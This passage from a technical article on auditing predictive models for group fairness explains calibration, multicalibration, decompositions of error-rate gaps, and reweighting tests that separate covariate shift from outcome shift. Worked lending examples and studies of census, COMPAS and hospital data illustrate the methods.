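| | FPR, A | FPR, B | FNR, A | FNR, B | PPV, A | PPV, B |
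|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct scores, different risks | 3.8% | 27.8% | 68.2% | 23.9% | 70% | 70% |
| Wrong scores, same risks | 3.8% | 30.8% | 68.2% | 27.3% | 70% | 40% |

An auditor could not tell from the error rates alone which row came from a faulty model. The positive predictive values (PPVs) differ because the faulty model flags 300 borrowers in B whose risk is only 30 per cent. Correct scores can also produce unequal PPVs, so the difference alone does not prove error. But here the group with the higher false positive rate also has the lower PPV. If the scores were correct and had the regular likelihood ratios that Camp assumes, that group's PPV would be at least as high as the other's. Tests for the cause of a gap in error rates use contrasts like this one.

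### Where the errors come from

A model's training data may include too few members of a group. If only 50 of a lender's 5,000 past borrowers were under 25, a few unrepresentative cases can determine what the model learns about them. Training also usually minimises the average error over everyone, which gives small groups little weight. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a learning algorithm that concentrates on the rest of the population and assigns everyone in a disadvantaged group the same low chance of repaying, including the members who would repay.

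A model can also be too simple. Suppose the risk of default rises slowly with debt up to some level and steeply after that. A straight line fitted mainly to people with small debts will understate the risk of a group whose members owe more. Collecting more data of the same kind would not fix this, because a straight line can't match the change in slope.

Calibration on pooled data can hide errors about one group when a covariate is less informative about that group. Suppose that older borrowers default at 50 per cent if their recorded income is low and 10 per cent if it is high. Younger borrowers, whose records miss much of their income, default at 30 per cent in both cases. With equal numbers in all four categories, a group-blind model gives a score of 0.40 to low incomes and 0.20 to high ones. Both scores are calibrated on the pool, and the average score in each age group matches that group's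 default rate. Yet the model overstates the risk of younger borrowers with low recorded incomes by 10 points and understates the risk of those with high ones by 10 points. A group-aware model would correct these errors by giving every younger borrower 0.30, but the lender would still have no way to tell which younger borrowers were riskier.

Outcome shift can also affect a whole group in the same direction. Corbett-Davies and Goel plotted reoffending in Broward County against COMPAS scores, which ignore sex. Women with a score of 7 reoffended less than half the time and men with the same score more than 60 per cent of the time. Women at 7 reoffended about as often as men at 5, and a difference of about two points persisted across the scale. Some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, therefore use separate tools for men and women. In this case a group-blind model is less accurate about women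 precisely because it treats identical records identically. (Wrong or missing outcome records cause errors too, but these can escape a check of calibration even within groups.)

### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide a group's error rate according to what would reduce it. They imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a new sample of the same size. For each person they compare the best possible prediction from the covariates with the prediction that most of these models would make and with the prediction of an individual model. The error rate then has three parts:

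- noise, the error that remains with the best possible predictions;
- bias, the error that arises because the majority prediction differs from the best one;
- variance, the error that arises because individual models depart from the majority.

The split works for false positive rates, false negative rates and overall error. (Where the majority prediction is wrong, a model that departs from it is right, so variance counts with a minus sign there.) With N, B and V for the three parts in groups 0 and 1, the expected gap is

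|(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|.

When the lender's scores are correct, the false positive rates of 3.8 and 27.8 per cent are entirely noise. When the model misjudges B, noise accounts for 3.8 points in each group, and the other 26.9 points of B's rate come from the 210 repayers whom the lender wrongly flags. Those points count as bias if most training samples would lead to the same mistake, and as variance if this lender merely had an unlucky sample. Either way, the estimation is biased in the broader sense, because the scores are systematically wrong about B.

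Chen and colleagues recommend a more flexible model when groups differ in bias, more data when they differ in variance, and new covariates when they differ in noise. They also prove that if noise differs between groups, a model without more information can have an expected error gap of zero only if it has more bias or variance than the best classifier. A designer who equalizes error rates in this situation makes some predictions worse.

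They tried the method on census records of 32,561 Americans, predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year without using sex as an input. The false negative rate was 38.8 per cent for men and 44.8 per cent for women, and the false positive rate was 11.1 per cent for men and 3.3 per cent for women. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the gap in false negative rates by 40 per cent, so variance caused much of the gap in small samples. They estimated by extrapolation that unlimited data would still leave gaps of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and 8 in false positive rates.

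More data would therefore do little to reduce the false positives. Men had the higher false positive rate and the lower false negative rate. We would expect this even from correct scores, because more men earned over $50,000. Estimates of the noise in overall error were also higher for men. By one method, they were 10 to 19 per cent for men and 4 to 7 per cent for women.

Other cases may need different remedies. When Chen and colleagues predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients from clinical notes, error rates for Hispanic and Black patients were very different, although their death rates were close, at 10.3 and 10.9 per cent. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12 to 30 per cent across ethnic groups, which suggests that a hospital might look for better covariates for those patients. Chen and colleagues also predicted book ratings, and their model did worse on books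 by women. They estimated that more reviews of those books might remove the gap completely.

The split has two weaknesses for an auditor. First, variance is easy to estimate by retraining on resampled data, but bias and noise are hard to separate when there are many covariates, because nobody knows the best possible prediction. Second, a difference in noise doesn't mean the covariates work badly for one group. With correct scores, the lender's groups differ in noise only because their members have different risks. New covariates improve predictions but can widen a gap in error rates. B's false positive rate fell when the lender lost a useful covariate, so regaining it would raise the rate.

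### What a better fit guarantees

Ordinary training doesn't aim at group calibration, but it often comes close. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, explain this with a model's excess risk. When we measure error by squared differences, excess risk is the average squared distance between the score and the true risk given both the covariates and group membership. They define a group's calibration error as the average distance between its members' scores and the outcome rates at those scores within the group, and prove that

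calibration error of group a ≤ 2 × √(excess risk ÷ a's share of the population).

If the excess risk is small, the scores can't be badly miscalibrated for any large group. For the model that is miscalibrated for B, the excess risk is 0.0144 and B's share of the population is one half, so B's calibration error can be at most 0.34. It is actually 0.048. If B were only 5 per cent of the population, the same excess risk would give a limit above 1, which rules out nothing. Liu and colleagues show that the form of the bound can't be improved in the worst case, but a lender would need a very small excess risk for the bound to be informative about a small group.

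Excess risk can also be split into three sources: the finite training sample, the limits of the type of model, and differences in true risk between people in different groups who have the same covariates. More data reduces the first, and a richer type of model reduces the second. The third is absent under covariate shift between groups. Under outcome shift it remains, however much data the lender collects, until the model has access to group membership or a good substitute for it.

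Better fit has the opposite effect on separation. Liu and colleagues measure the failure of separation by how far the average score for each combination of group and outcome lies from the average for everyone with that outcome. This separation gap satisfies

separation gap ≥ C × Q − 2 × √(excess risk),

where Q is the average distance of the groups' base rates from the overall base rate, and C is the fraction of the variance in outcomes that the covariates and group membership can't explain. In the lender's original groups, Q is 0.12 and C is 0.72. With correct scores the excess risk is zero and the floor is 0.087, which is exactly the size of the gap. Any excess risk above 0.0019 would bring the floor down to zero, so a poor model might satisfy separation while a good one can't.

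Closer fit therefore strengthens the guarantee of group calibration and makes a failure of separation unavoidable when base rates differ. The formula gives only a minimum for the gap, so a closer fit doesn't always widen it. The formula also concerns average scores, so two groups can still have equal error rates at a single threshold, as groups D and E did. Adding covariates, unlike fitting the existing ones more closely, lowers C, and the minimum would disappear if the new covariates made prediction perfect.

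Liu and colleagues' experiments agree with the theory. They fitted logistic regressions to income records for 48,842 people. Leaving out sex or race made the scores only slightly less well calibrated by group, and the groups' confidence intervals overlapped in every tenth of the score scale. As the training data grew, the differences between groups in outcome rates at the same score shrank, approaching zero for race, but the separation gap did not shrink.

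Overall accuracy is still a poor substitute for checking the groups. In *Multicalibration Boosting*, Ye and Li (2026) simulated data in which sex and ethnicity affected a numerical outcome. Random forests, which average many decision trees, often had a lower overall error than a linear model but larger average errors within groups. A linear model fitted by least squares has an average error of zero in the training data for any group included as an input, but a forest doesn't have this property. When Ye and Li removed sex and ethnicity from the inputs, the linear model's group errors grew. These results don't contradict the bound, which limits the worst case but doesn't rank models that fall within it.

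### Multicalibration

Checking calibration separately for two large groups can still miss errors about smaller groups within them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed multicalibration, which requires a score to be approximately calibrated for every group in a long list. The groups may overlap and need not be legally protected. For example, they could be all combinations of four recorded attributes, provided each group is large enough.

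Their procedure starts with any score and repeats a simple correction:

1. Divide the score scale into intervals.
2. For each group on the list, compare the average score with the outcome rate among the members in each interval.
3. If the two differ by more than a chosen tolerance, shift the scores of those members by the difference.
4. Go through the list again, since one correction can disturb another, and stop when no difference exceeds the tolerance.

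The model whose predictions were wrong for group B also shows why it matters how many groups the lender checks. Suppose that recent late payments identify the 100 borrowers in each of groups A and B whose true risk is 0.70. The lender first checks calibration only for A and B, and then also checks it for late payers.

| Borrowers | Number | True risk | Original score | After checking A and B | After adding late payers |
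|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, late payers | 100 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| A, middle risk | 300 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| A, low risk | 600 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| B, late payers | 100 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| B, middle risk | 300 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| B, low risk | 600 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Checking A and B makes the score calibrated in both, but 400 borrowers in B now score 0.40, so the lender still phones them all and B's false positive rate is still 30.8 per cent. When the lender adds late payers to the list of groups to check, it finds that 70 per cent of those scoring 0.40 default, and it raises their score. Of the other 300 borrowers in B at 0.40, 30 per cent default, so the next pass lowers their score. A and B then both have a false positive rate of 3.8 per cent. A's lower-risk borrowers still share a score, because no group on the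 list separates them.

The procedure must end because each correction moves the scores closer to the true risks. Shifting the scores of a set of people to that set's outcome rate lowers the total squared distance from the true risks by the number of people times the square of the shift. The first correction in the example moves the scores of 100 borrowers from 0.46 to 0.70, which lowers the distance by 100 × 0.24² = 5.76. The distance can't fall below zero, so the number of corrections above any fixed size is limited.

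The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it rises steeply as the tolerance or the size of the smallest group falls. The procedure may also fit chance patterns, because each correction affects which sets of people it examines next. Deng, Dwork and Zhang (2023) note in *HappyMap* that a designer can guard against this by using a fresh sample in each round or, if data are scarce, special methods for reusing the old one. Searching a very long list of groups is harder to avoid. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that finding a miscalibrated group is in general as hard as a learning problem with no known fast method.

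In theory, multicalibration reduces accuracy only slightly. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that a multicalibrated score can match the best model in any chosen class to within a small amount that depends on the tolerance. Ye and Li found a trade-off in practice, because with a limited sample the later corrections begin to fit noise and overall error rises. They recommend stopping early and give a stopping rule that still guarantees multicalibration up to the tolerance.

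Multicalibration doesn't aim to equalize error rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a company that predicts Tay-Sachs disease, which is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. A multicalibrated score should reflect that difference while still distinguishing between people within each population, even if Ashkenazi customers then receive more false positives.

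### Calibration when the mix of people changes

The averaging formula also shows that pooled calibration can fail when the mix of groups changes. In the example where the model misjudges B, the score of 0.46 matches the pooled default rate only because four fifths of the borrowers who receive it are in B. If the lender's next customers include three members of A for every member of B, 52.9 per cent of those scoring 0.46 will default, even though nobody's risk has changed. But if the default rate at each score equals the score in both groups, any weighted average of the two rates does too, so the score stays calibrated whatever the mix.

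Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to covariate shift at deployment in *Universal adaptability*. Shimodaira's remedy needs new weights for each new population, but their method builds a single estimator from the original data, using multicalibration over a collection of possible weightings as well as groups. They report that it is competitive with methods tailored to each population. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) restate the result in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*. A score remains calibrated in a new population if the collection includes the ratio of the new population's density to the old one's. Suppose the lender expects the share of customers under 30 to change, but not the mix of files within each age group. Then the score only needs to be calibrated among those under 30 and among everyone else, and the lender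 doesn't need to know the new share in advance.

The guarantee depends on anticipating the right kind of change. Ye and Li found that the benefit depends on how well the corrected model can represent the weights for the new population. Outcome shift is harder to handle. Wu and colleagues extend the weightings to depend on outcomes as well as covariates, but a score that satisfies all of them may not exist. For example, a weighting equal to the outcome itself would require perfect prediction.

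### Measuring what the pooled figure misses

An auditor who checks a thousand groups will find large errors in some of them by chance. *Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that allows for this. For each group, it adds up outcomes minus scores over the range of scores that gives the largest total, positive or negative, and divides that total by the group's size. It then scales the result by the random noise expected in a group of that size and composition, and reports the value for the worst group. If we ignore chance, the model that misjudges B has an error before scaling of zero on the pooled data and 0.048 in each group, which is about four times the expected noise.

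Guy and colleagues tested the measure on census data from 10,680 households in Orange County, California, using a model that predicted whether a household owned a tablet computer. Recalibrating the model on pooled data reduced the pooled error to 0.0138, slightly less than chance alone would produce on average. The error for the worst of up to 1,000 groups was 0.041, three times as large. In a bigger sample from the whole state, the pooled error was 0.0037 and the worst group's was 0.017. The worst of many groups looks bad partly by chance, so these ratios somewhat overstate the hidden error.

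Without the scaling, the measure was nearly useless. In the statewide data, it rose from 0.41 to 0.53 after recalibration because it picked out tiny groups with noisy results, even though calibration had improved on the other measures. But the scaling gives less weight to small groups, so a serious error about a few people can go unreported while a milder error that affects many is reported.

### Redlining

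Even calibration within each group can conceal harm. Redlining is the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, and Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that does something similar by scoring applicants only by postcode. Suppose that in the north of a city, 60 per cent of applicants have a true risk of 0.10, 30 per cent have 0.30 and 10 per cent have 0.70. In the south, the shares are 20, 30 and 50 per cent. Groups A and B have the same mix of risks within each area, but 900 of A's 1,000 applicants live in the north and 900 of B's 1,000 live in the south.

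The bank scores northerners 0.22 and southerners 0.46. Both scores are exactly calibrated in both groups. If the bank refuses anyone at 0.40 or above, it turns away 100 applicants from group A and 900 from group B, and 46 per cent of those refused in each group would have defaulted. But half of the 900 have a true risk of 0.30 or less, and the bank would have lent to them if it had used their whole files. The false positive rate is 7.1 per cent in A and 86.2 per cent in B. Using the whole files would lower these rates to 5.6 and 24.5 per cent, so most of the gap comes from the bank's choice to ignore information in the files.

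Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that anyone can construct such a score by merging low-risk and high-risk people and giving them all their average risk. If a group's average is above the threshold, merging puts its low-risk members above the threshold too, and if the average is below, merging puts its high-risk members below it. A bank might do this on purpose, or an inexperienced designer might do it by accident by leaving out useful covariates.

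A multicalibration check could reveal the postcode score's errors if the list of groups included one such as southerners with no late payments. If those were the applicants with a true risk of 0.10, they would score 0.46, but only 10 per cent of them would default. The bank could not put them on the list, however, if it had never recorded payments or anything else that distinguishes them.

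## Which tests can separate covariate shift from biased estimation?

An auditor can look for biased estimation by comparing the outcomes of people with the same score, comparing error rates among people with similar files, or comparing the model with a better one. Each test needs more data than the one before, and none detects every kind of error.

### Calibration curves by group

The simplest test needs only each person's group (A), score (R) and outcome (Y). Its null hypothesis is sufficiency, Y ⊥ A | R, meaning that people with the same score have the outcome equally often in every group. The auditor sorts the scores into bands and calculates each group's outcome rate in each band, with a confidence interval. Pfohl and colleagues use ten bands with equal numbers of people. Some other tests use decisions instead of scores.

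Suppose the lender's model gives the same score to borrowers with a true default risk of 0.30 and those with a risk of 0.70. In the original groups, A has 300 borrowers at 0.30 and 100 at 0.70, while B has 300 and 500. Of these 1,200 borrowers, 600 default, so a shared score of 0.50 is calibrated on the pooled data. But 40 per cent of the 400 borrowers in A default, and 55 per cent of the 800 in B. The 95 per cent confidence interval for A runs from about 35 to 45 per cent, so the score is clearly too high for that group. With only 40 borrowers in A and the same default rate, the interval would run from 26 to 55 per cent, and the auditor could not rule out a true rate of 50 per cent.

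Wide score bands can also make outcome rates differ between groups when the scores are correct. If a band runs from 0.50 to 0.70 and B's members are mostly near the top, B will have the higher outcome rate. Narrower bands reduce this problem but leave fewer people in each.

Matching calibration curves are weak evidence that the scores are good, because a calibrated score can ignore most of the information in a file. *Assessing model calibration with boosting trees* (2026) tried a test that draws a band around the calibration curve and rejects a model if any of its estimates fall outside the band. The test rejected two overfitted models when 60 per cent of the data was used for training, but it did not reject a homogeneous model, which gives every case the same estimate.

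*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) defines strong calibration as predicted risks matching observed risks at every combination of covariates, and describes this as practically unachievable. It suggests calibration plots for subgroups as an intermediate check. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), which concerns skin cancer detection, describes a cumulative-sum test that checks all subgroups of the audit data for miscalibration in one pass, so auditors don't have to list the subgroups in advance.

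### Reweighting one group to resemble another

If the auditor also has the borrowers' files, it can ask what one group's error rate would be if its members had the other group's files. With correct scores, the lender's false positive rate is 3.8 per cent in A and 27.8 per cent in B. To make A resemble B, we count each of A's borrowers at 0.10 as a third of a borrower, each one at 0.30 as one, and each one at 0.70 as five. The reweighted group has 200, 300 and 500 borrowers at the three risks, like B. The lender phones 150 of its 540 repayers, which is 27.8 per cent. The gap has closed, so the difference in files accounts for all of it. (Some studies of chest X-rays get the same effect by drawing a new test set in which the groups match.)

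A weight of five does no harm here, but if A had almost nobody at 0.70, a handful of people would need huge weights and would decide the result. Pfohl and colleagues avoid this in what they call controlled evaluation by reweighting the whole population, including the group itself. The procedure is:

1. Choose a control variable V, which can be the covariates X, the outcome Y or the score R.
2. Train a classifier to estimate P(A=a | V), the chance that a person with a given V belongs to group a.
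3. Use that chance as each person's weight and calculate the population's weighted performance, M.
4. Subtract M from the group's own performance to get the statistic T, and resample the data many times to get a confidence interval.

The null hypothesis is {R, Y} ⊥ A | V, meaning that people with the same V have the same mix of scores and outcomes in every group. If it holds, T differs from zero only by chance. In the lender's case, the weights for B are 0.25 at 0.10, 0.50 at 0.30 and 0.83 at 0.70. Applying them to B's 2,000 borrowers gives weighted counts of 200, 300 and 500, so M is 27.8 per cent and T is zero.

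No weight can exceed 1, which keeps the estimate stable, but a large group is compared mostly with itself. In the example where A and B have the same risks but the model misjudges B, the false positive rates are 3.8 and 30.8 per cent, a gap of 26.9 points. All the weights are equal because the groups have the same distribution of risk, so M is the pooled rate of 17.3 per cent and T for B is 13.5 points, half the gap. If B made up 90 per cent of borrowers, T would be only 2.7 points. An auditor who wants the size of the gap between two groups should therefore compare them directly where the weights are small enough to give a stable estimate.

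Reweighting correctly leaves the gap open in this example, but only if the auditor leaves the postcode out of X. The model misjudged B because it treated a postcode as a sign of risk. If the auditor controls for income, debts and late payments, the two groups match and the whole gap of 26.9 points remains. If the auditor also controls for the postcode, the gap disappears, because the model treats everyone with the same file and postcode alike. In general, controlling for every input to a group-blind model also controls for the inputs it misuses.

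### Which control fits which setting

Pfohl and colleagues drew causal diagrams of how groups can differ to work out when each control should remove a gap. The diagrams attribute group differences to an unobserved factor that is more common in one group and affects the covariates or the outcome, and do not treat group membership itself as a cause.

In one family of diagrams, the covariates cause the outcome, as debts cause defaults. The groups may then differ through covariate shift, outcome shift or both. In the other family, the outcome causes the covariates, as a disease causes symptoms, and the groups may differ through label shift, presentation shift or both. Under presentation shift alone, the disease is equally common in both groups but causes different symptoms.

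The table lists the controls guaranteed to remove a difference in performance. A "best" model is one whose scores are exactly correct given its inputs.

| How the groups differ | Best group-blind model | Any group-blind model | Best group-aware model | Any group-aware model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | X or score | X | X or score | None |
| Label shift | Y | Y | Score | None |
| Outcome shift, presentation shift or a combination | None | None | Score | None |

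Without a control, not even the best model is guaranteed to perform equally well in every group in any of these settings.

Controlling for X works under covariate shift because people with the same file have the same risk and, if the model is group-blind, the same score, so neither their scores nor their outcomes depend on their group. Controlling for the score works whenever the model is the best possible one with access to group membership, because its score then contains all the information about the outcome in the file and group membership. This second control tests sufficiency, so it repeats the comparison of calibration curves but gives the result as a single number.

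Controlling for Y does not change an audit of false positive or false negative rates, because each rate already compares people with the same outcome. It does matter for measures such as overall accuracy. Under label shift, a group-blind model has the same false positive and false negative rates in both groups, however accurate it is. A gap between groups in either rate is therefore evidence against pure label shift.

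An auditor rarely knows which row of the table applies, but can partly infer it from test results. If a group-blind model's error-rate gap remains after controlling for all its inputs, covariate shift can't be the only difference between the groups. If the gap closes, covariate shift is a possible explanation, but the table shows that under covariate shift even a very bad group-blind model passes this test.

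### Simulations and census records

Pfohl and colleagues checked the table with simulated data, using 50,000 records to train each model and 20,000 to test it. In the covariate-shift simulation, a single covariate averaged −2 in one group and 0 in the other, but had the same effect on risk in both. In the outcome-shift simulation, the covariate had the same distribution in both groups, but it raised risk in one and lowered it in the other.

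The results largely matched the theory. For group-blind models, controlling for the covariates X removed the difference in average log loss, a penalty for confident wrong predictions, only under covariate shift or when the groups' covariates barely overlapped. The same pattern held for the other measures tested. In all the other settings, adding group membership to the inputs improved log loss, but it often lowered one error rate while raising the other. A change in the false positive rate alone therefore doesn't reliably show whether a model has improved.

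They then used Californian census records from 2013 to 2018, for which nobody knows the right causal diagram. One task was to predict which of 950,197 workers earned more than $50,000 a year. The share who did ranged from 20 per cent among Hispanic workers to 50 per cent among white workers. The other task was to predict which of 729,432 people on low incomes had public health insurance. The share who had it ranged from 29 per cent among Asian people to 51 per cent among Black people.

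Controlling for X explained much more of the difference in performance between ethnic groups for income than for health insurance, and adding ethnicity to the income model improved it only slightly. For health insurance, controlling for X generally did not explain the differences, and adding ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group. The group-blind model gave people with the same covariates the same score, so the remaining differences had to come from their outcomes. People with the same recorded age, income, disability and so on were not equally likely to have public insurance in each group, and fitting the same covariates better would not have changed that.

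The income task also seems to contain an ordinary estimation error. The group-blind model failed the sufficiency test for a group labelled "Other", which combined American Indian, Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander residents and had only 8,910 members. Adding ethnicity as an input did not fix this, but training a separate model for each group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the single model may have fitted this group poorly because it had so few members.

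### Testing for outcome shift without the model

Controlling for X assumes that people with the same X have the same risk in each group. In *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, Oda (2026) tests that assumption directly, without using the audited scores. The auditor trains one classifier to predict a person's group from X, and another to predict it from X and the outcome Y. If adding Y improves the predictions, the outcome must depend on the group in a way that X doesn't explain. The auditor measures the improvement as the first classifier's log loss minus the second's on held-out data.

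Under pure covariate shift, the measure's true value is zero, however different the groups' covariates are. Its maximum is ln 2, or 0.693. For the lender's groups A and B, the best possible guess of a borrower's group from the file has a log loss of 0.568, and learning who defaulted doesn't reduce it. If the file lacked the covariate that separates borrowers at 0.10 from those at 0.30, these borrowers' default rates would differ by about 5 points between the groups, but the measure would rise only to about 0.0015. The difference can therefore matter to a lender even when the value is small, and an auditor needs a large sample and a significance test to interpret it.

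Oda provides such a test by comparing the result with artificial data in which the outcomes don't depend on the group. In the COMPAS data, the dependence on sex was 6.2 standard errors above this control, which agrees with the finding that women reoffended less often than men with the same score. The dependence on race was only 1.7 standard errors above it, which was not significant. In a census dataset on income, the figures were 9.3 for race and 3.9 for sex.

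The result for race in COMPAS is consistent with covariate shift but does not prove it, because the test may have missed a dependence that exists. The result also concerns only the people and their records, not the scores they received, so COMPAS could still have scored them badly.

Oda's measure is also zero where only one group has people with a given file, and in that case the data can't show whether there is outcome shift. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, argue that the usual definition of outcome shift fails there, and propose one that compares people with neighbouring files.

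### Splitting a performance gap into parts

Real groups often differ in both their covariates and their risks given those covariates. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) split a difference in performance into the parts due to each cause. They designed their method, DISDE, for a model that performs worse in a new place than where it was trained, but it can also compare two groups.

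We can compare outcomes for people with the same X only where both populations include such people, so DISDE constructs a third, shared population. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of x in the two populations, the frequency of x in the shared population is proportional to p(x)q(x) ÷ (p(x) + q(x)), which is small wherever either is small. The weights come from a classifier that predicts which population a person belongs to, and people for whom the prediction is least certain get the most weight.

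The change in average loss from the first population to the second is then the sum of three terms:

- the change from the first population's covariates to the shared ones, using the first population's outcomes;
- the change from the first population's outcomes to the second's, among people with the shared covariates;
- the change from the shared covariates to the second population's, using the second population's outcomes.

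The outer terms measure covariate shift and the middle term measures outcome shift. With correct scores, the lender misjudges 18 per cent of A (30 needless calls and 150 missed defaulters per thousand) and 26 per cent of B. In the shared population, 39 per cent of borrowers are at 0.10, 39 per cent at 0.30 and 22 per cent at 0.70, and the error rate is 22.2 per cent whichever group's outcomes we use. The three terms are therefore 4.2, 0 and 3.8 points, so the method correctly attributes all 8 points to covariate shift. Cai and colleagues warn against reading much into the split between the two outer terms.

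They tested DISDE on 2018 census data, using shifts they had created themselves. An employment model trained in West Virginia without education data was 70 per cent accurate there and 61 per cent accurate in Maryland, where people are better educated. DISDE attributed much of the drop in accuracy to the middle term. Adding education to the covariates raised accuracy in Maryland to 70 per cent. As with the lender's simpler model, a missing covariate had turned covariate shift into outcome shift.

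In another test, they trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to everyone. Most of the loss fell in the third term, which indicates people unlike those in the training data. Collecting data on all ages raised accuracy from 66 to 73 per cent. When young people were included with other ages but overrepresented, the first term was larger, and reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69 to 80 per cent.

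*A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) applies similar reasoning to credit scores. It measures performance by KS, the largest gap between the cumulative score distributions of defaulters and repayers. In one simulation, high-risk borrowers grew from 35 to 75 per cent of the total and KS fell from 51.3 to 21.5 per cent. Reweighting the old data to the new mix gave 20.7 per cent, so the mix explained the fall. In another simulation, KS fell from 74.6 to 27.3 per cent although the covariates stayed the same. Reweighting gave 75.4 per cent, so a change in mix did not explain that fall.

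In the second simulation, the classifier trained to distinguish old borrowers from new ones had an AUC of 0.644, compared with 0.5 for guessing, even though there was no covariate shift. An auditor who took that AUC as proof of shift would have been wrong, while the reweighted performance led to the right conclusion.

*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for estimating how much each covariate contributes to a performance gap, which the size of the covariate term alone doesn't show. The method first splits the gap into three parts, due to differences in baseline variables such as age and sex, differences in the other covariates given the baseline variables, and differences in outcomes given all of these variables. It then assigns each of the other covariates a Shapley value. For the outcome part, for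 example, this is the average increase in how well the shift is explained when the covariate is added to each possible set of the others. The method also provides confidence intervals for its estimates.

In their first case, a model of hospital readmission was 70 per cent accurate for patients in general and 53 per cent accurate for those with heart failure. The drop came mainly from covariate shift. Nearly every variable had a different average in the two groups, but two diagnoses, one related to drugs or toxins and one to mental illness or substance use in remission, had the highest estimated contributions to the drop. More than 80 per cent of the hospital's heart failure patients reported current or past substance use.

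In the other case, Feng and colleagues trained a model of public health insurance on people in Nebraska and tested it on people in Louisiana, where accuracy fell from 84 to 66 per cent. The main cause was outcome shift, and annual income contributed most. They suggest that the cost of living may be the reason, as the same income may buy different amounts in the two states.

### Finding which subgroups are affected

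Average gaps can hide a severe problem in a small subgroup. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a method that searches for such subgroups. The user chooses the smallest subgroup worth finding and the largest drop in performance to tolerate. SHIFT then tests the null hypothesis that covariate shift causes no drop larger than this in any subgroup of at least the chosen size, and separately tests the same hypothesis for outcome shift. To avoid mistaking chance patterns for real ones, it uses part of the data to find a suspicious subgroup and the rest to test it.

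If either test rejects its null hypothesis, SHIFT tests for a simpler explanation. For each chosen set of variables, the null hypothesis is that a change involving only those variables explains the drop in every subgroup. SHIFT reports the sets for which it can't reject this hypothesis. This reverses the logic of the earlier tests, so a small sample, which makes rejection harder, can lead SHIFT to report many sets.

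In simulations, SHIFT detected an outcome shift confined to one subgroup in 56 per cent of trials, compared with 26 and 6 per cent for two general tests of whether distributions differ. It detected covariate shift in 94 per cent of trials, compared with 0 and 46 per cent for the same two tests. But in the covariate-shift simulation it recovered the true subgroup with only 41.9 per cent accuracy, so an auditor should treat the subgroup it reports as a rough description.

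Singh and colleagues also studied health insurance in Nebraska and Louisiana. They found a subgroup, about half of the Louisiana sample, in which outcome shift reduced accuracy by 19.4 points, compared with an average drop of 13.7 points. Demographic variables could explain the drops from both kinds of shift. Feng and colleagues had singled out income, but they had used sex, age and race as baseline variables, which their method doesn't rank, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

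Singh and colleagues found a more definite cause in a hospital example. A readmission model trained at an academic hospital was 6.1 points less accurate at a safety-net hospital, which serves a different population, and 15.4 points less accurate in a subgroup with 42 per cent of the patients. The number of emergency department visits was the leading explanation for both covariate and outcome shift. When they checked the records, they found that the two hospitals extracted this number differently. After they corrected it, covariate shift no longer caused a significant drop in accuracy in any subgroup. The apparent difference between patients was partly a difference in record-keeping, which reweighting would not have revealed.

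*FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) searches for subgroups within a single dataset, using methods that psychologists developed to check whether a test measures the same thing in different people. It handles continuous covariates such as age without cutting them into bands, and it separates systematic bias in a subgroup from greater variance. In simulations, one version detected real differences more often than SliceLine, an existing tool, with a satisfactory rate of false alarms.

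### Comparison with a better model

In the earlier example, the model gives the same score, 0.50, to borrowers at 0.30 and borrowers at 0.70. Everyone with that score gets a call, so the false positive rate is 30.8 per cent in A (240 out of 780) and 66.7 per cent in B (360 out of 540). If we reweight A to B's covariates, A's rate rises to 66.7 per cent. If we control for X, we therefore attribute the whole gap of 35.9 points to covariate shift. But correct scores would leave a gap of only 23.9 points, so the other 12.0 come from the model.

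The reweighting correctly shows that A and B differ in their files, and that this model would have given the two groups equal results if they didn't. But the test takes the model as given and checks only whether the groups' files explain its results. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, noting that under covariate shift an arbitrarily poor group-blind model passes the test just as the best one does. DISDE has the same weakness, since its middle term is zero for this model.

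To find such errors, the auditor trains the best benchmark model it can on separate data, using all the recorded covariates and group membership. It then scores the same people with the benchmark and the deployed model, and compares the models' squared error or log loss within each group. The null hypothesis is that the deployed model predicts as well as the benchmark in every group. If the benchmark predicts better, the auditor applies the lender's threshold to the benchmark's scores and recalculates the error rates.

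If the benchmark recovers the true risks, the deployed model is worse for both groups, with a mean squared error of 0.154 in A and 0.218 in B, against 0.138 and 0.186 for the benchmark. The 12.0-point change in the gap understates the harm, since the false positive rate is 26.9 points higher than necessary in A and 38.9 points higher in B.

The next table compares the tests on four examples. Gaps are differences in the false positive rate, in percentage points. Controlling for X means reweighting A to match B's distribution of X.

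| Example | Gap | Gap after control for X | Equal default rates at each score? | Gap with correct scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct scores, groups with different risks | 23.9 | 0 | Yes | 23.9 |
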